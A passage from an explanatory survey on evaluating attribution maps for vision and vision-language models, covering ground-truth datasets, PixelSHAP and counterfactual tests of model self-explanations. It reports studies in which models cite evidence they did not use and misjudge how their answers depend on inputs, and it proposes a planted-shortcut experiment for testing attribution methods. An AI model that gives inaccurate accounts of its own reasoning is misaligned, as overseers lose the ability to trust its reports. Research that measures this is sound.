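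*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defends that definition by appealing to what people want from explanations. A doctor who sees a highlighted region can't tell whether the model treats it as a sign of disease or uses it to cancel noise, and a scientist can't conclude that the region has anything to do with the disease. These are good reasons to interpret a map carefully, but they don't make it unfaithful to the model. In the cube example, changing the floor changes the answer, so the network did use the floor.

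Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right definition depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease needs one that is true to the data. A test of what a VQA model used also needs explanations that are true to the model, so low scores on *XAI-TRIS* don't show that a method is unfaithful.

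Suppressors also weaken the case for the 2026 dataset by Domeniconi and colleagues. It contains circles, squares and triangles, filled or hollow, placed on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The colour, size, angle and position of each shape are random, and all six classes have the same mix of backgrounds. Four kinds of network reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds they had not seen. Domeniconi and colleagues infer from this that the networks relied on the shapes, and they call any importance assigned to the background "definitely an error".

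The researchers are right that the background can't predict the class, but a network may still need it to work out where a shape ends. A hollow circle also differs from a filled one in that the background shows through the middle, so a mask of the outline alone would leave out useful evidence. The researchers assumed they knew the network's rule because of the design of the data and the network's high accuracy, and did not test it by changing the images.

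They used the dataset mainly to compare metrics that evaluate attribution maps without ground truth. Average Drop agreed least with the ground truth, and their own combined metric agreed most. Average Drop was also the worst on the bird images from FunnyBirds, where the scores come partly from removing parts of the bird, so that result doesn't depend on the assumption about the shapes.

### Known rules and answer-based labels

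CLEVR-XAI also infers its key from accuracy and random scenes. The main difference between the tests is how much their designers checked in the trained model:

| Test | Evidence about the model | Images | Do several objects interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | Every step known | Coloured patches | Yes, the patches compete |
| SMERF | Answers checked for each combination of objects | White objects on black, or on photographs | In five of seven rules |
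| CLEVR-Hans | Accuracy falls when the shortcut stops working | Rendered scenes | Yes, each class needs two objects |
| Watermarks | Performance falls when the shortcut stops working | Photographs | Not by design |
| XAI-TRIS | Accuracy only | Shapes on noise or photographs | In one of four tasks |
| 2026 shapes | Accuracy only | Shapes on drawings | No |
| CLEVR-XAI | Accuracy only | Rendered scenes with questions | In many complex questions |

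Knowing a model's decision rule in advance makes the ground-truth labels more certain, but the tasks are less natural. A SMERF network gives one of two answers and always applies the same rule. The Relation Network in CLEVR-XAI has 28 possible answers and must use different objects for different questions, as a practical VQA model would, but there is more doubt about which objects it used.

Kim and colleagues suggest that SMERF gives a rough upper limit on how well a method would do on harder, more realistic tasks. Their results with stadium backgrounds support this. But an artificial test can be unusually hard for some methods, as CLEVR-XAI's small objects were for Grad-CAM.

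When a model's decision rule is known, an attribution method's failure is more informative than its success. If a method highlights the wrong object in a picture with only three objects, nobody should trust it on a more complicated model without further evidence. A method that succeeds on the simple picture may still fail elsewhere. Failure is harder to establish with CLEVR-XAI, because a faithful map can score low if the label is wrong.

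### A question set with a planted rule

CLEVR's software could combine verified rules with ordinary questions. Every scene would contain one small yellow cylinder, the marker, and other objects with random attributes. Two networks would train on the same scenes and questions. The first would learn only from true answers. The second would learn to answer every question about material with the marker's material and all other questions correctly, so it would still have to read the question and find the right objects.

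Because the materials are random, the two rules would disagree on roughly half of the questions about other objects' materials. Each set of training answers would therefore fit only one rule.

The most useful test scenes would be those where both rules give the same answer. If the blue sphere and the marker are both metal, both networks should correctly answer "metal" to "What material is the blue sphere?" CLEVR-XAI would use the sphere as the mask for both, but a faithful map should highlight the sphere for the first network and the marker for the second. A method that highlights whatever object the question mentions would score well on the first network and close to 0 on the second.

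Researchers could verify the rule separately for each question by rendering the scene again with a rubber sphere, then with a rubber marker, then with a new material for each of the other objects. The first network's answer should change only when the sphere's material changes, and the second's only when the marker's does. No object would disappear, so the scenes would still resemble those the networks were trained on. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies a related filter to a classifier built on the vision-language model Gemma-3-4B, keeping only inputs where the prediction follows a planted shortcut despite contrary evidence.

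A comparison such as "Is the blue sphere the same material as the yellow cylinder?" would test interaction between objects. With only two possible materials, changing the material of either object reverses the true answer. If the network's answer also reverses in both cases, the key would contain both objects, and neither would be redundant.

A third network could show whether shortcuts also arise without false training answers. It would learn from true answers in scenes where the marker usually has the same material as the object in the question. An experiment by Johnson and colleagues suggests that VQA models can pick up such regularities. They trained models on scenes in which cubes had four of the eight colours and cylinders had the other four, then tested them with the colours swapped. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the accuracy of a model with attention fell from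 85% to 51%. Its accuracy stayed about the same on questions about the colour of spheres, which could have any colour in both sets of scenes.

Changing materials would not reveal every object that a network used. To find the blue sphere, the network might compare the sphere's shape or colour with those of its neighbours, and changing a neighbour's material would not affect this comparison. The researchers would also have to vary the neighbours' other attributes and record changes in the network's scores as well as its answers.

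## Letting a vision-language model write the questions or name the objects

Question programs need a complete record of the scene, which ordinary photographs don't have. Some researchers therefore use a vision-language model for the labelling. This is a large model that takes images and text and replies in free text, so it can write a question and name the object needed to answer it. Researchers can also ask the model they are testing which part of the image its answer is based on.

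### Questions and labels from GPT-4o

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, used photographs from COCO, a large collection in which people have drawn boxes around everyday objects. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each photograph with its boxes, wrote a question that requires attention to one object, and named that object. Goldshmidt then used the named objects as ground truth to test PixelSHAP, a new attribution method.

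PixelSHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It outlines the objects in a photograph, hides some of them, reruns the model on the same question and measures how similar the new reply is to the original. To do this, it converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An object's importance is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a team contributes to a result. Here it is the change in similarity when the object is revealed, averaged over every order in which the objects could be revealed one at a time.

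In the scene with two red cubes, suppose the reply "no" has a similarity of 0.4 to the original "yes". Whichever cube appears first raises the similarity from 0.4 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each cube comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.3, whereas removing one cube at a time would give both 0. In practice, PixelSHAP hides each object on its own and then samples a few combinations. It makes only slightly more queries than there are objects, so it may still miss redundant evidence.

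The table shows how often PixelSHAP's ranking agreed with GPT-4o's label, along with two baselines that ignore the question.

| Model tested | Named object ranked first | Named object in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 53% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50% | 83% |
| Baseline: most central object | 37% | 76% |
| Baseline: largest object | 23% | 61% |

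When PixelSHAP ranks a different object first, the attribution may be wrong, the model may have used something else, or GPT-4o may have named the wrong object. Bad labels can't explain all the misses, because every model was scored against the same labels and there was still a gap between Gemini and LLaVA.

Some of the misses clearly came from PixelSHAP itself, because the result for Gemini changed with the type of mask while the model and labels stayed the same. It was 67% with a rectangular mask that left neighbouring objects visible, 58% with a plain rectangle, which can cover parts of the neighbours, and 60% with a mask that followed the object's outline and so left a recognisable silhouette.

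Goldshmidt concludes from the gap between models that more advanced models attend more precisely to the relevant objects. The gap might also arise because a weaker model's wording changes more erratically whenever anything is hidden, which would make its attributions noisier.

The labels are hard to assess because Goldshmidt reports no human check of them. CLEVR's software rejects a question if its answer doesn't depend on every object it mentions, but GPT-4o's questions weren't filtered this way. For "What is the man about to hit?", GPT-4o might name the ball, although a model could also answer from the racket and the court. People could check a sample of the labels, and editing the named object out of the photograph would test whether each model had used it.

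When GPT-4o is the model being tested, the labels are close to a self-report, because GPT-4o both named the object and answered the question. PixelSHAP agreed with GPT-4o's labels less often when it tested GPT-4o than when it tested Gemini, so there is no sign that the labels were biased towards GPT-4o.

### Asking a model where its evidence is

Xiong and colleagues asked models directly for their evidence. They used the chest X-rays in MedGround-Bench, where editing the region that experts had marked changed the model's answer. When a prompt asked for the coordinates of boxes around the evidence, the overlap with the experts' boxes (IoU) was only 8.2%, 2.5% and 7.6% on the three datasets. The overlap was roughly three to five times as high when models described the region in words and a medical segmentation program outlined it.

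The low scores for coordinates probably reflect difficulty producing coordinates more than failure to identify the evidence. On ImaGenome, experts had marked about 39% of the image, so roughly 39% of a randomly placed box should be marked area. The models' boxes averaged 15%. A result below chance suggests a technical fault, such as coordinates on the wrong scale or replies with no usable box.

Gradient-weighted attention produced boxes around almost everything and still scored about the same as words, so the higher scores for words don't show that the models could identify their evidence. The outlined regions contained 75% to 86% of the marked area, which is easy when a region is as large as the lungs.

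Asking the same models to draw a box around the heart, without making a diagnosis, would show whether they can give coordinates at all. In a rendered scene, researchers could avoid coordinates by letting the model choose from a list of the objects. But even a correct choice could come from general knowledge. A model that has learned from textbooks that doctors diagnose an enlarged heart from its outline could name the heart even if it had based its own diagnosis on something else.

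### Checking the report against the model's behaviour

One way to check a model's self-report is to edit whatever it cites in the image. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) treated a model's explanation as a hypothesis that an edited image could disprove, starting with 120 examples. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 300 image-question pairs.

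In the larger test, a language model picks out up to two visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes them. The model under test then answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether both the answer and the explanation fit the edited image. The answer doesn't always have to change. If a model recognised a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still answer "car" after the headlights are removed, but its explanation must no longer cite the headlights.

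The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 60% of these tests, and the others passed 44% to 57%. In one case, a model cited the strings of a racket. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The automatic judgments seem reliable, since they matched the human judgments in 83 of the 88 cases on which two annotators agreed.

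A failure doesn't necessarily mean the first explanation was false, because the model may have misread the edited image. A pass is also weak evidence. Suppose a model recognised the car from the road around it but cited the headlights. After the edit it could cite the tyres instead and pass, even though neither feature had mattered. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency.

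*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures influence more finely. The researchers told eight models to mention only the objects relevant to their decision. They then removed one small object from each photograph, whether or not the model had mentioned it, and measured the shift in answer probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes. A move from 80% and 20% to 50% and 50% counts as 0.3. If the explanations are faithful, models should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

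Mentions and shifts were only weakly correlated. When models answered first and explained afterwards, the average correlation was 0.30 on one set of photographs and 0.26 on the other. We shouldn't expect a perfect correlation, because an object is either mentioned or not, while the shifts vary continuously. Even so, the explanations often left out influential objects and included unimportant ones.

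The researchers also tried a pass-or-fail version, on which the same explanations averaged about 0.95. A model failed only if removing an object changed its preferred answer and its explanation had not mentioned that object. The high score means little because answers rarely changed.

The most direct approach is to ask a model whether its answer would change and then check. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) did this with whole inputs instead of single objects. In one task, they gave models a film's plot summary without its poster and asked for the film's genres. They also asked what the answer would be with the poster, then supplied the poster. Other tasks used mathematical problems in text and picture form, or views from different cameras on a car.

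The ten models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, greatly underestimated how often a missing input would change their answers. The median share of answers that changed was 70.1% on film genres and 28.7% on the driving questions, while the median predicted share was at most 9.6% on any task. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input.

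Two features of the test exaggerate the gap. An answer about genres is a set, so adding or dropping one genre counts as a change. The prompt also included a hint that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that hint for two models, the median predicted change on film genres rose from 10% to 32%. But across all the alternative wordings they tried, actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 cases.

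The models' accounts of answers they had already given were also inaccurate. When the models had both the plot and the poster, their accounts implied for 49% of films that the plot alone would have produced the same genres and the poster alone would not. This was true for only 26%.

Rendered scenes would allow the same test on single objects. A model that has answered "Is there anything else the same size as the metal sphere?" could predict how it would answer if one of the small objects were removed. The software could then render that scene, and the model could answer the question again. The prediction would be right if it matched the model's new answer, even if both were wrong about the scene.

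### Evidence that is present but doesn't decide the answer

A model may also look at the right object and still give the usual answer instead of the one the image shows. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers edited images to change the answer to counting questions, such as how many legs an animal has. A small model, Qwen-3B, answered correctly on 138 of the 197 original images but on only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it repeated its original number after the edit. It was probably giving the usual number, so an explanation that it had counted would have been false.

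The repeated answer doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the extra leg or detected it but didn't use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two failures with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. They studied wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph.

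In the two models tested, the image comes before the question, and each position can use information only from earlier ones. The internal representation of an image patch therefore can't depend on the question. The probe turns each patch's representation into a ranking of words and checks whether the correct word, such as "yellow", tends to rank above the other colours within the object's region. It combines the results from every layer. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself.

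Both probes gave a positive result for 84.4% of the wrong answers from LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In these cases, the correct information was apparently present, but the model gave another answer.

Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the evidence is present. Let m be the share of errors in which the evidence is missing, and n the share in which the probe detects none. They added noise to the object and measured q, the share of the same errors in which the probe then detected no evidence. They assume that the probe detects nothing at least that often when the evidence is missing, so n is at least q × m, and m is at most n/q. For example, if n were 16% and q were 70%, m would be at most 23%, and the evidence would be present in at least 77% of errors. The actual lower bounds were 77.5%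 for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

They then strengthened the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence, compared with 12% of the others. The difference supports their account, but three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, and the change made about 5% of previously correct answers wrong.

Some of the "errors" may be caused by the labels. The researchers reduced the possible shapes to round, square, curved, triangular and curly, and labelled octagonal objects "triangular". A model that called an octagonal sign "round" would have been marked wrong, and a probe trained on the same labels could make the answer look like a case where the model had the right evidence but didn't use it.

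The word "unused" may also overstate what a probe can establish. A classifier may be able to decode a colour from a layer even if the later layers can't use it. The model may also have used the object even though another cue outweighed it. The objects mattered in general, since heavy noise over them raised LLaVA's error rate from 39% to 75%.

The evidence is strong enough to support the narrower conclusion that finding the right object in a model's internal activity doesn't establish that the answer depended on it. An attribution method that follows what the model represents could highlight the correct object even when the answer depended on something else. The study covers wrong answers, so its percentages don't apply to correct ones, but a model could also answer correctly without using the object it represents, with no loss of accuracy. Changing the object's colour and checking whether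 the answer changes to match would reveal this.

### Which words to explain

The Relation Network gives each of its 28 possible answers a single score, so an attribution method can explain the score of the chosen answer. A vision-language model instead produces a probability for each token it writes, so researchers have to decide which of these probabilities to explain.

Suppose a model answers a question about a sphere's material with "The sphere next to the red cube is metal." The table shows invented values for how much each word's log probability falls when we hide one object and keep the preceding words the same.

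| Hidden object | "sphere" | "red" | "metal" | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.59 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| Red cube | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The cube is more important for the whole reply, while only the sphere matters for the word that answers the question. Both attributions are correct, but an evaluator who compares the attribution for the whole reply with a mask of the sphere will record an error.

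PixelSHAP has a similar problem because it compares whole replies. Hiding the cube might remove a phrase from the reply without affecting the answer, yet this could reduce the similarity more than changing the answer from "metal" to "rubber", which alters only one word.

Restricting replies to one word would avoid this, but many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written that the sphere has sharp reflections and must be metal, it can take its final answer, "metal", from its own text. If researchers hide the sphere but keep that text, the probability of the answer may hardly fall. An attribution map for the answer would then be almost blank, even though the sphere determined it through the written reasoning.

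Xiong and colleagues kept the original text when they applied MedFocus, their own attribution method, to replies with reasoning. They summed the drops in probability across the whole reply, which captures an image's effect on the earlier words. This approach needs only one run of the model for each hidden region and avoids random variation in wording, but it counts words that contributed nothing to the conclusion.

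That may have affected which regions MedFocus selected. On ImaGenome, its selections included the left lung in 75% of cases when models answered directly and 87% when they reasoned first. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models attend to broader regions when they reason. But longer replies that mention the lungs more often could produce the same increase, and the two modes used different sets of questions.

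The alternative is to let the model write new reasoning for each edited image. This captures the object's full effect on the answer, but a trivial change to the image can also alter the reasoning. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, researchers ran photographs through the editor with instructions to change nothing. They compared the average shift in one model's answer probabilities with the shift after an object was removed:

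| Order | Nothing removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.079 | 0.138 |

When the model reasoned first, the average shift with nothing removed was more than half as large as the shift with an object removed. This extra noise may help explain why, across all eight models, mentions in reasoning written before the answer matched the shifts less well (average correlations of 0.20 and 0.13) than those in explanations written afterwards (0.30 and 0.26). The researchers interpret the difference as lower faithfulness, but the noise would weaken the correlation even if the reasoning described the model's evidence equally well.

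For a question about material, a clearer target would be the difference between the scores for "metal" and "rubber" when the model gives its answer. Arras, Puri and colleagues used a similar difference between singular and plural verbs. Researchers could measure the metal–rubber difference once with the original reasoning fixed, and again with new reasoning for each edited image, averaged over several runs. The gap between the two results would show how much of an object's effect passed through the written reasoning.
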